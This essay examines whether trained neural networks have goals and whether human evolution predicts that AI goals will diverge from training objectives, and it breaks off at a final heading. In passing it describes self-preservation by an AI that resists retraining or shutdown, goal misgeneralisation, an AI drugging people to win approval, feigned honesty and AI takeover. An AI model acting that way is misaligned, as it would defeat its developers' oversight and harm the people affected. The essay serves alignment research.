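# Evolution, bacteria and the goals of trained neural networks: what biological comparisons show and what looking inside adds

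## What does it mean to say that a trained network has a goal?

AI safety researchers want to know what a trained system will pursue once people use it. Many of them reason from biology. Natural selection shaped humans for reproduction, yet humans use contraception, and some researchers expect training to leave a similar gap between what it rewards and what the finished system pursues. Critics answer that training works too differently from evolution for the comparison to hold, and that a neural network, unlike a brain, is a "white box" (a phrase with several meanings). Both sides talk about goals, but it is not obvious what it takes for a network to have one.

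### Training and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input, which might be a passage of text or the state of a game, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The results, called activations, go to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, which in a language model is a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next.

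Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Developers choose a training objective, a rule that turns the network's outputs into a score. If lower scores are better, the score is a loss: a language model's loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next. In reinforcement learning the outputs are actions, the score is a reward, and higher is better. Gradient descent then changes every weight a little in the direction that most reduces the loss:

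w_new = w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights and L for the loss. The gradient ∇L is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased. The learning rate η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

A network with one weight can illustrate a training step. Suppose it multiplies its input by w, w is 1, and the right answer for the input 2 is 6. The network outputs 2, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is −16, so raising w slightly reduces the error. With a learning rate of 0.01, w becomes 1.16, the output becomes 2.32, and the error falls to about 13.5. Training a large model adjusts billions of weights at once in this way, over a very large number of steps. The update formula contains weights, an error and slopes, but no term for what the network is trying to do, if it is trying to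 do anything.

### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection is the change in a population's heritable traits caused by differences in reproduction. It happens wherever individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants leave more offspring than others. An organism's fitness is roughly its expected number of offspring.

In a population that reproduces by copying, 10 per cent of individuals might carry a gene variant. If carriers leave 1.1 offspring on average and the rest leave 1.0, the carriers' share in the next generation is 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.90), or about 10.9 per cent. After 23 generations it is about half. In general, a variant's share is multiplied each generation by the ratio of its carriers' fitness to the population's average fitness. Random copying errors, called mutations, supply new variants.

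Inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's success in spreading copies of its genes, both through its own offspring and through its relatives. A worker bee usually has no offspring, yet the genes behind her labour spread because the sisters she helps to raise carry copies of them. In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton expressed the condition for a helping gene to spread as rb > c, where r is the relatedness between the helper and the relative, b is the benefit to the relative, and c is the cost to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene that leads its bearer to have one fewer offspring and a sibling to have three more will spread, since 0.5 × 3 is greater than 1.

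In *AGI safety from first principles*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes an agent's design objectives, which are the things selection or design made it good at, from the agent's own goals. Evolution gave insects instincts that sustain complex societies, and no insect needs to understand what those instincts achieve. A network could likewise be good at its training objective without having a goal of its own.

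### Reading a goal from behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of when it is right to ascribe beliefs and desires to a system. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we work out its physical makeup and apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do what it was built to do, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predict that it will act on them. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted from the intentional stance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

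Dennett's intentional stance does not give everything goals, because he requires that attributing beliefs and desires add predictive power. A lectern's behaviour fits the hypothesis that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this adds no predictive power, since we already knew that the lectern would stay put. We choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it then predicts behaviour successfully is an objective fact.

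Later researchers turned this into mathematics. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to compute, from behaviour alone, the probability that a system is an "agent", best described by the function it optimises, rather than a "device", best described by a mapping from inputs to outputs. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a supposed goal helps in predicting behaviour. Its example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The method takes a range of model mice that pursue the cheese with different degrees of competence, finds the one that best predicts the real mouse, and compares its predictions with those of a coin flip. If the real mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model has an average log-probability of −0.50 and the coin flip −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse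 that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

These are behavioural goals, which predict what a system does without implying anything about its insides. Ngo doubts that they will be much help with AI, because practically any behaviour maximises some utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), and the intentional stance works only for someone who already knows roughly which goals to expect. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the same problem for language models. An observer can assume that an animal has drives such as feeding and fleeing, and infer its beliefs from its actions, but a language model's drives and beliefs are both unknown, and many combinations of them fit what it does.

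### Looking for a goal in the mechanism

Ngo therefore prefers a "cognitive" definition, based on how a system arrives at its actions. He lists six abilities, each a matter of degree, that make a system more goal-directed: self-awareness, planning, choosing plans by their outcomes, sensitivity to distant effects, internal coherence, and flexibility when circumstances change. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives a narrower definition, under which a system plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes.

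Some systems fit this description almost by design. PlaNet, a reinforcement-learning agent that Ngo and colleagues discuss, generates many possible sequences of actions. It uses one learned model to predict where each sequence would lead and another to estimate the reward, then uses these estimates to refine its plan. If the reward model has learned to represent desirable outcomes, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals. A single network with no separate planner might do something equivalent within its weights and activations, but Ngo and colleagues say it is an open question to what extent existing networks do this.

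*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post that came out of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the two approaches. It defines a system as mechanistically goal-directed if one can separate it into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues the goal. An inner goal is an outcome that a trained system represents internally and uses to choose actions, whether or not that outcome matches the training objective.

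The two accounts differ on whether an ordinary thermostat has a goal. In the old mechanical kind, a strip of two metals bends as it cools, closes a switch and starts the boiler. Dennett is willing to predict that the thermostat will turn the boiler off once it "believes" that the room has reached the desired temperature. Under Ngo and colleagues' definition, it has no goal, because nothing in it predicts an outcome or chooses between actions. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett offers a condition that explains why the case feels borderline. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different inputs, and no single physiological explanation covers just those behaviours, but talk of wanting food unifies them. A thermostat's behaviour needs no such unifying, because the bending strip explains all of it.

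The disagreement affects what people predict. A hot lamp next to the thermostat keeps the boiler off while the room gets cold. Anyone who knew how the thermostat's strip responds to heat would have predicted this. Those who had said the thermostat's goal was a warm room must now add that it falsely believes the room is warm.

Dennett concedes that the device in a thermostat could also regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. As a system gains more senses and more ways to act, fewer interpretations fit, and its internal structure has to be rich enough to support those that remain. The two accounts might therefore agree about complex systems, and the post on mechanistic goal-directedness conjectures that whatever behaves as if it has a goal will turn out to contain one. Nobody has shown that this holds for networks,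 and a bacterium swimming toward sugar is a difficult case for both accounts.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that neither behaviour nor internal states provide an objective measure of goals. A mouse's behaviour does not settle whether it wants this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Internal states do not settle it either, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a problem for reading goals directly from weights, but it is weak evidence about large networks, where researchers mostly study activations and can intervene on them.

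### Why good behaviour in training leaves the goal open

Two programs can both play noughts and crosses perfectly, one by searching ahead through the possible moves and the other by looking up each position in a giant table. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* points out that they play identically until someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The searching program then still plays perfectly, while the table loses to almost anyone. Psychologists use the same idea to test animals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes experiments in which a rat learns its way to water in a maze and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, researchers take this as evidence of a goal. If it keeps going there, they suspect a habit.

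Training rarely includes such a change. If two inner goals lead to the same actions in every training situation, they get the same score, so the training objective does not favour either one. Other factors, such as the network's architecture and initial weights, determine which goal it ends up with, if either. The two goals lead to different actions only out of distribution, in situations unlike those in training.

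Ngo and colleagues describe a case from earlier work in which an agent was rewarded for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In testing there were more keys than boxes, and the agent still competently collected keys it had no use for. Keys were a proxy, something that accompanied success during training and that the agent pursued instead of success. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that training a model on an objective does not guarantee that it will pursue that objective rather than a proxy. This finding concerns a behavioural goal and does not establish that the agent represented keys as an outcome to aim at. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) is explicit that its definition of the phenomenon requires no internal representation of a goal.

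Even knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to get the best average outcome and has learned exactly what each does in its training population. Doctors then use it on patients whose blood pressure a separate drug has fixed. Two different internal models of the disease fit all the training data equally well. Under one model, the first treatment now succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent. Under the other, the first succeeds 40 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent. An observer who has seen only the AI's behaviour in training therefore cannot tell which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues also prove that training behaviour can sometimes rule out some choices, and that this is easier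 when the new condition was already common in training.

Language models raise the same problem in practice. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to move to a goal square on a grid. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. Perhaps keys attract the model as a proxy for progress, or perhaps it misjudged what the key was for. We cannot tell which from the moves alone, and Arghal and colleagues note that there is no established method for attributing goals to such systems.

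### When an analogy supports a prediction

With training behaviour so inconclusive, people look to cases where the outcome is already known, and biology supplies several. An argument by analogy takes something true of one case, the source, and expects it of another, the target. It supports a prediction if it passes three tests:

1. The claim about the source case is true.
2. The cause at work in the source case is also present in the target.
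3. No known difference between the two cases cancels that cause.

An account of human evolution, if true, could show that a process which selects for one thing can produce a mind that pursues another. To expect that outcome from gradient descent, one also has to know what caused it in humans and whether training a network involves the same cause. Research on the sweetener saccharin illustrates why the cause matters. In the 1970s researchers found that rats on very large doses developed bladder tumours, and many people feared the same for humans. The finding was reason enough to check, because it showed that saccharin could cause tumours in a mammal. Later work traced the tumours to a precipitate that forms in rat urine at such doses and injures the bladder. Human urine differs enough that the precipitate does not form in it, so the rat result gave no reason to predict tumours in people.

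## How does the argument from human evolution run, and does human biology support it?

The best-known biological argument about the goals of AI starts from contraception. The desire for sex spread because sex led to children, but contraception lets people satisfy that desire without having children. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, have done much to turn this into a prediction about AI, most recently in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

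### The argument and its examples

Versions of the argument differ in wording, but most follow this outline:

1. Natural selection shaped human minds by favouring traits that raised inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The resulting humans do not aim at inclusive genetic fitness. They want things that used to go along with it, such as sex and sweet food.
3. Once humans had the technology, they found ways to get those things without the genetic benefit.
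4. Gradient descent shapes a network in a similar way, by favouring whatever inner workings improve its score.
5. So an AI trained on some objective will probably aim at something else, and the gap will widen once the AI can do things that it could not do in training.

If the claims about humans are false, the resemblance between gradient descent and natural selection hardly matters, so the human case comes first.

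*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, gave the comparison its technical vocabulary. It uses "mesa-optimiser" for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, and gives humans as an example produced by evolution. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) drew a stronger lesson, in passages that Kaj Sotala quotes and disputes in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*. Yudkowsky holds that even thorough training on an exact loss function does not produce an AI that represents this function internally and keeps pursuing it in new surroundings. He adds that human behaviour diverged from fitness only long after farming began, when a burst of new technology, including contraception, arrived too fast for natural selection to respond.

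Soares's version concerns what he calls the "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new kinds of task but its good behaviour does not. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a written dialogue between a critic and a defender of the argument, quotes the central passage. In it, Soares argues that apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, since they could not have worked out what either did for their genes. Humans can work this out, yet they did not switch to pursuing genetic fitness for its own sake. They "invent condoms", and they would resist anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food. The human example matters because humans are the only animals known to understand genetic fitness. Other animals, such as beavers, do not pursue it as such either, but they have no idea what it is.

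The food examples work the same way. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why natural selection gave humans a taste for sugar rather than a concern for nutrition. Our ancestors had to eat long before they could understand metabolism. A gene linking sweetness to pleasure made a small change to an existing reward system. Caring about nutrition would have taken genes for the concept of health, for knowing which foods are healthy, and for connecting both to appetite. Liking sugar was a good enough proxy for nutrition while the sweetest foods around were ripe fruit and honey. Ice cream has more sugar and fat than almost any wild food, and people eat much more of it than is good for them. Sucralose is a more extreme case, because it tastes sweet but supplies no energy. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares says more generally that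 a small difference between what our ancestors pursued and what helped them became a big one after "a technological upgrade".

Yudkowsky and Soares also use the peacock's tail, which AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents alongside sucralose. The tail makes the bird easier for predators to see and slows its escape, and someone who knew only the rules of natural selection would have struggled to predict it. Biologists explain the tail by sexual selection. Peahens prefer males with showy tails, and the extra offspring outweigh the added risk, so the tail raises fitness. It shows that selection can produce surprising results, but unlike sucralose it involves no gap between what an animal wants and what spreads its genes.

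### Executing adaptations

Evolutionary psychologists had reached a similar view of human motives decades earlier. A comment under Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* gives the history. Before the 1980s, researchers often modelled animals as if they were trying to maximise inclusive genetic fitness. The models were useful for studying how animals forage or care for their young, but hardly anyone thought they described what goes on in an animal's head. In the late 1980s, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby explicitly rejected the idea that animals and people decide by maximising fitness. They proposed instead that many specialised adaptations each track something that tended to correlate with fitness, such as food, mates, territory or kin. Their work led to the slogan that organisms are adaptation-executors, not fitness-maximisers.

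Beavers illustrate the difference. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* mentions studies in which beavers plugged holes in response to the sound of running water and ignored visible leaks that the researchers had silenced. An intact dam helps a beaver survive, but the adaptation is a response to noise. Because natural leaks are noisy, this response works nearly as well as understanding dams would and requires much less brainpower. An animal could not usefully track fitness itself, because it cannot perceive how many grandchildren it will have, and by the time the number is known, it is too late to act on it.

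This affects what we can learn about AI from contraception. If Cosmides and Tooby are right, humans have many drives and no single goal to compare with fitness, so we can't say that they were supposed to have one goal and ended up with another. Some of these drives, like the urge to blink, barely count as goals. Others, like the wish for a child, involve picturing an outcome and planning for it, and only these are inner goals. A trained network might also end up with a jumble of habits and partial drives. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something like this, at least at first, and compare today's AIs to squirrels that hoard nuts by instinct.

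### How strong a conclusion?

People have used the human case to support conclusions of very different strength. The most modest is that an inner goal *can* differ from the objective that shaped it. One clear case is enough to show that selection can produce this result, and even harsh critics of the argument usually accept that it can. Like the rats with bladder tumours, the human case gives researchers a reason to look for the same result in neural networks.

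Showing that inner goals *usually* differ from training objectives takes more evidence, because frequency is hard to estimate from one species. As far as anyone knows, evolution has produced a mind capable of understanding genetic fitness only once. Adding other animals to the sample does not help much, because a squirrel, for example, could not have represented fitness whatever natural selection had favoured.

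Yudkowsky and Soares go further by claiming that nobody can predict *how* an AI's goals will differ. In AI Frontiers' summary, an AI's preferences could be as hard to foresee as the peacock's tail, or as humans making music and rollercoasters. Human biology gives this mixed support. Nobody could have predicted that humans would enjoy rollercoasters, but a biologist would have predicted many other human desires, such as those for food, sex, safety and the welfare of one's children. Ecologists could not have used models that treat animals as fitness maximisers if selection pressures were no guide to behaviour. The predictions fail mainly when the surroundings change, and humans changed their own surroundings. Yudkowsky and Soares expect powerful AIs to change theirs too. For instance, an AI trained to get expressions of approval might discover that it can get more of them by drugging people.

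Soares treats the question of how much harm a gap would do as a separate matter. He thinks it should be uncontroversial that humans are not literally maximising fitness, and offers some thought experiments for anyone who doubts it. He asks whether you would let someone replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that calculated where to settle. He also asks whether you would agree to be killed if your atoms went into a machine that spread your genes as effectively as possible, an offer that a true fitness maximiser would eagerly accept.

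Soares's more controversial claim is that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that humans care about fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He argues that the best option by any standard is often extreme, and that two standards that give similar results in ordinary cases tend to give different results in extreme ones. Love for children evolved because it helped genes to spread, but parents who love their children would go on loving them even if the children somehow gave up their genomes. The thought experiments are convincing about humans, but they do not show how far apart an AI's goals and its training objective would be initially, or whether its developers would notice in time.

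### Was fitness the target of selection?

Sotala disputes the argument's starting point, that natural selection optimised humans for fitness. He argues that selection targets traits, and that fitness measures how strongly selection favours them. He imagines someone breeding moths for a light colour. A hundred moths carry 120 copies of a "light" gene variant and 80 of a "dark" one. The breeder lets all the moths with two light copies breed, three-quarters of those with one of each, and half of those with two dark copies. If each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the light variant passes on 5,400 copies and the dark variant 2,600. The variants' fitnesses are the number of new copies per old copy, which is 45 for light and 32.5 for dark. The breeder wanted light moths, and these numbers show how much that preference helped the light variant, so it would be strange to say that the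 breeder was optimising for fitness. Sotala points out that the calculation is the same if birds, rather than a breeder, determine which moths reproduce.

The traits that selection favours also keep changing. Dark peppered moths spread in English cities when soot blackened the surfaces they rested on, and light ones came back when the air cleared. Some bacteria make a poison along with its antidote, and kill neighbours that have neither. Once every survivor has the antidote, the poison is a waste of energy, and selection favours bacteria that stop making it. The antidote then becomes useless and disappears too, after which selection favours making the poison again. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. A bush that evolves a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their water, but once the whole population has trunks, every plant is growing wood with energy that used to go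 into fruit.

Someone training a network to classify pictures uses the same criterion throughout. Sotala therefore thinks the right human parallel is selection for a particular concern, such as caring for one's offspring, which humans still have. If anything, he says, human history is weak evidence that what we train into an AI will last as its capabilities grow.

In a long exchange under Sotala's post, a commenter called leogao accepted most of the biology but rejected the conclusion. Dark moths spread in sooty cities because they survived and reproduced better there, so survival and reproduction explain the whole sequence of changes, which no single colour can do. In the breeder's case, by contrast, the preference for a colour comes first and fitness follows from it. Criteria also shift outside biology. When a program such as AlphaGo learns the board game Go by playing against versions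 of itself, a trick that wins early on stops earning any reward once its opponents learn to defend against it.

Sotala replied that AlphaGo's reward was always for winning. The bacteria, he thought, were more like a Go program rewarded for winning until it won consistently, and then for losing. But leogao seems to be right, because at every stage of the bacterial cycle the bacteria that leave more descendants spread, and making poison is a tactic that sometimes achieves this. In any case, the argument from human evolution needs only the claim that certain desires spread because they led to surviving children, and that people keep those desires where they no longer have that effect. It does not require evolution to have had an objective.

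Sotala agrees with this weaker version. He objects to a stronger one, which holds that humans now do things "completely divorced" from what selection favoured, and that we should therefore expect an AI's behaviour to become practically unrecognisable too. For leogao, the weaker version is enough, because an unchanged drive can produce very different actions. For almost all of history, curiosity, altruism and the fear of death could not have led anyone to eradicate a disease, and then they suddenly led people to eradicate smallpox. Sotala answered that our distant ancestors would have understood the project perfectly well and might have cheered. He thinks we would generally be happy if an AI's drives carried over to new situations in such a recognisable way. That does not follow, because motives we can understand may still be dangerous to us. By Sotala's own account, we can also understand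 a warrior who valued killing and enslaving the neighbouring tribe.

Another objection concerns what a gene is. Natural selection spreads heritable traits, along with whatever material carries them, but popular versions of the argument sometimes describe it as favouring the largest number of copies of a molecule. An organism that kept ten copies of its genome in every cell would have ten times as much DNA and no more descendants. This somewhat weakens the argument behind Soares's question of whether parents would object if their children moved to silicon and left their genomes behind. If the children kept their parents' traits and passed them on, the parents would not obviously have failed by the standard of natural selection. The objection does not extend to contraception, since people who have no children do not pass on their traits in any material, except through relatives.

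### Infanticide and sperm banks

Sotala also thinks that contraception is a poor example. The example suggests that the desire for sex used to be enough to produce the next generation, but a baby dies without years of care, so our ancestors must also have wanted to keep and raise children. They also had ways of limiting family size. Sotala quotes *The Anthropology of Childhood* on the Ache, foragers in Paraguay who disposed of about a fifth of their children, and on the Ayoreo of Bolivia, among whom 54 of the 141 births in one fieldwork study ended in infanticide. Foragers, who have to carry their small children, have smaller families than farmers, whose children can soon work.

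Sotala concludes from this that evolution gave people several desires, including the desire for children, and a way of weighing them that responds to circumstances. The same weighing may explain why families are small today. The desire for children has also persisted. In a 2022 study he cites, only 22 per cent of respondents neither had children nor wanted any.

Another comment under his post replies that infanticide is about the worst possible substitute for contraception. By the time a baby is born, its mother has already gone through the dangers and physical strain of pregnancy, which is why contraception has large effects wherever it becomes available. The comment gives donating to sperm banks as a better example. A man can have hundreds of children this way with less effort than many people put into a video game. Most men could find this out in seconds, yet serial donors are extremely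 rare.

Sotala answered that there were no sperm banks in the environment where human desires evolved, so selection never favoured a desire to use them. This is correct, but defenders of the argument would explain the example the same way. Selection favoured responses to the cues present at the time, and men who respond this way now pass up what may be the largest reproductive opportunity men have ever had. Sotala's evidence about foragers does rule out one version of the argument, in which modern people have acquired new desires. People still have the old desires, which now have different consequences.

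### Do eight billion people count as a success?

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* judges evolution by its results. Cannell says that if we score a species by how many copies of its genes exist, humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape. That figure is reasonable, since there are about eight billion humans and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. He doesn't think it matters that people don't calculate their genetic fitness, because a brain that tried to would probably have been a bad design, and the mixture of drives that evolution produced worked. He also argues that if intelligent species regularly drifted away from reproduction, we should find ruins left by earlier ones that died out, and nobody has found any.

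The absence of ruins left by other species is weak evidence. No other species is known to have built cities, so there may have been no others that could fail in this way. Cannell also acknowledges that nobody would be here to discuss the matter if our own ancestors had died out. That leaves a sample of one species that has done well so far, which gives little support to either optimism or pessimism.

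Cannell's main opponent, who writes as TekhneMakre, objected that natural selection favours gene variants that make up a growing share of the population, whether or not the population itself grows. TekhneMakre describes a variant that helps its carriers but harms the species as a whole. Suppose, for example, that carriers always have 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, but that the variant's spread gradually reduces everyone's number of offspring, by 20 per cent once everyone carries it. The variant still becomes universal, because carriers do better than non-carriers at every stage. Each individual then has 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times as many offspring as before, so a population that used to be stable shrinks by 12 per cent every generation, even though natural selection favoured the variant throughout its spread. Cannell replied that the choice of measure is a detail, because humans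 are not a failure on any reasonable measure.

The two then discussed the point in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, where they disagreed largely over whether to judge individuals or the species. Cannell prefers the species, because in many species most individuals never reproduce, and natural selection could not work unless some reproduced less than others. On this view, a childless person is no sign that anything has gone wrong. TekhneMakre's evidence, however, was that many people could easily have more children, know this, and choose not to, rather than simply that some people have none. Cannell pointed to men who go to great lengths to father children through sperm donation, in some cases committing serious crimes to do it. TekhneMakre agreed that such people are probably pursuing something like genetic fitness, but replied that there are very few of them.

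High numbers are also a poor guide to what a species wants. A commenter on Cannell's post suggested measuring success by total body mass, on which only cattle are ahead of humans. But cattle are numerous because farmers breed them, so their mass is no evidence of what cows want. Human numbers are a little more informative. They grew with farming, sanitation and medicine, which people adopted largely to feed themselves and keep their children alive, so for thousands of years the old drives served fitness better as human abilities grew. *dx26's shortform* observes that people still have strong desires to eat, stay alive and find mates, even in modern societies, which are very unlike the surroundings in which humans evolved. It concedes that the desire to reproduce has weakened.

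The optimistic case looks weakest on births. A commenter on Cannell's post gave the world fertility rate as 2.3 children per woman, a little above the 2.1 or so that keep a population stable. The United Nations published the same figure in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990, and counted more than half of all countries as below 2.1. Without migration, a country that stayed at 1.5 would shrink to about 71 per cent of its size with each generation, and to about 3.5 per cent after ten. Low fertility is most common in rich countries, where children are most likely to survive. Population growth since the invention of farming makes humans look like a success, but current births in countries such as South Korea and Italy suggest the opposite, even though human desires have stayed much the same.

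The decline in fertility might not last. Groups that have more children will make up more of each later generation, and if a wish for large families is partly heritable, it will spread. Other commenters reply that culture changes much faster than genes and that no community has avoided falling fertility. Even if natural selection does reverse the trend, it will do so over many generations, as people who want large families replace those who want small ones, without making anyone now alive care about genetic fitness.

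Most people's wish for there to be future people who resemble them overlaps only partly with fitness, even if one takes it as a wish for their genes to continue. Natural selection favours some variants over others, but hoping that humanity will go on does not involve preferring anyone's variants. And a couple who want two children and stop at two are not trying to have as many descendants as they can.

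By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had stopped saying that humans are misaligned with evolution, on the grounds that evolution does not plan and has no goals. TekhneMakre still claimed that a process selected very hard for one thing and produced minds that try to do another. That claim is about the motives of individuals, so neither a population boom nor a fall in births can refute it. Individuals are also the better comparison for a single powerful AI. Cannell's optimism depends on large populations, in which people who have many children make up for those who have none. He grants that the comparison no longer holds if the first AI to pass some threshold takes over the world, though he considers such a takeover unlikely. He likens it to one medieval person taking over the world by magic, and gives a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by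 the standard of genetic fitness.

### If humans cared only about their genes

Humans care about things other than preserving their genes. It is odd to treat this as bad news about AI, because the opposite precedent seems more worrying. Suppose evolution had produced people who cared only about preserving their genes. Natural selection repeatedly changes which genes are around based on the behaviour they produce, and training repeatedly changes a network's weights on the same basis. People might then have argued by analogy that training tends to produce AIs that care only about preserving their weights. Such an AI would have an obvious motive to stop its developers from retraining it or switching it off.

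The puzzle arises partly because the comparison can be drawn in two ways. If genes correspond to weights, a perfect fitness maximiser is like an AI that protects its weights. If fitness corresponds to the training objective instead, it is like an AI that pursues exactly what its developers scored, which would be good news if they had scored what they wanted. We can't determine from biology which correspondence to use. Under either one, the underlying worry is that the same behaviour in training could come from different goals. For example, a desire for sex, a desire for descendants and a desire to copy one's DNA could all have served our ancestors well. Anyone who already accepts this learns little more from the fact that humans ended up with some desires and not others.

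Evidence from humans may be more useful for narrower questions, such as how well a particular aversion carries over to new circumstances. People who set themselves on fire left fewer descendants, and people today want to avoid burning. Ancestors who killed at random risked death or exile, and most people today are very reluctant to kill, even when refusing would harm them considerably. This is mildly encouraging for training AI to avoid violence. But the reluctance varies from person to person, and people can overcome it when the incentives are strong enough. It may also weaken as the method becomes less like anything our ancestors knew, so someone who could not kill with a rock might be able to kill with a drone.

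## Do the differences between natural selection and gradient descent break the comparison?

The argument from human evolution supports a prediction about AI only if gradient descent involves whatever caused the gap between people's desires and their genetic fitness. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that gradient descent does not in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), an essay that won first prize in a contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy. He attributes the gap to features of evolution that no sensible AI developer would copy.

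### Genomes and brains

A change in the genome affects an adult's desires indirectly. It changes how the brain grows and what it finds rewarding, and desires then develop through experience. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte. That is too little information to specify each of the roughly 100 trillion connections in an adult brain individually.

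Pope therefore describes two nested processes. The outer loop is natural selection, which changes genomes over generations. The inner loop is learning within one brain during one life, driven by reward circuits and by errors in the brain's predictions. Nothing in the inner loop refers to genetic fitness, and nothing corrects a child during its life for learning to want things that don't help spread its genes. People inherit tongues that detect sugar and circuits that make sweetness pleasant, but they don't inherit a taste for ice cream. A child comes to want ice cream by eating it. Natural selection can alter the tongue or the circuits over many generations, but it cannot alter that child's wants.

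Gradient descent has no such intermediary. It changes the weights, which produce the behaviour that the training objective scores. It also works with much more feedback. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the optimist points out that the only feedback in natural selection is which gene variants spread, while developers can supply as much supervision as they like. A language model gets a score for every word it tries to predict, whereas a human life gives natural selection little more than a number of descendants. Many different sets of drives would have produced enough descendants, so it is not surprising that humans ended up with a peculiar set.

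The pessimist accepts that the two processes differ but denies that the differences affect his conclusion. He thinks that what a search finds, and how the result behaves afterwards, depends on the training cases, the later cases and the search method. He also thinks humans are the only known example of such a search producing general intelligence. The two characters agree on more than they admit, since neither believes that rewarding a behaviour automatically produces a mind that wants the reward. The optimist thinks developers can learn to predict which training setups lead to which behaviour, but the pessimist thinks they will not learn enough in time.

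Gradient descent acts directly on a network's weights, but it changes whichever ones reduce the loss, whether they encode a goal, a fact or a habit. Acting on the weights puts it closer to behaviour than natural selection is, but not obviously closer to goals. Some AI training also has an intermediary. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train one network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train another. The reward model stands between human judgement and the finished system, somewhat as reward circuits stand between fitness and desire. The parallel is loose, because developers can inspect the results and retrain the reward model within weeks.

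A more important difference is that our ancestors had ideas about children, family and status but no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not favour people who valued it. A language model, by contrast, has read a great deal about honesty and helpfulness before its developers start rewarding either. One obstacle that kept people from valuing fitness is therefore absent, and training could produce a system that aims at honesty itself. It could also produce a system that aims at something that usually accompanies honesty, such as appearing honest.

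### Was anyone trained on the savannah?

The evolution argument usually treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as the new situation. Pope objects that no human brain moved from one to the other. The brains of people alive today started learning what they like at birth, in a world that already contained supermarkets. The equivalent in AI would be to train a network on one set of data, train a new network of the same design on different data, and find that the two behave differently. This would not count as a failure of the first network to generalise.

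He is right about learned wants, but circumstances still changed for the outer loop, natural selection. It shaped the reward circuits when nearly everything sweet contained energy, and the same circuits now respond to sucralose. The genome's instructions for building a learner therefore carried over badly. Their closest equivalent in AI is what developers fix before training begins, such as the network's architecture and the rule for giving rewards. The human case may then be a warning that the same reward rule can produce quite different wants when the learner's surroundings change. It gives weaker support for predicting that a finished network will pursue something new once people start using it.

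Some people did encounter contraception partway through life. Regulators in the United States approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960, and women who were already adults had acquired most of their desires without it. Those who started taking it did not need new desires. These women are closer to a trained system in a new situation, although their brains kept learning. This evidence comes from learning within a lifetime, which Pope considers much more informative than evolution.

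Fresh training runs are not very reassuring either. If what a mind wants depends heavily on the details of its training, each new AI model, trained on new data with new methods, might want something different from the last.

### Speed, culture and sudden gains in ability

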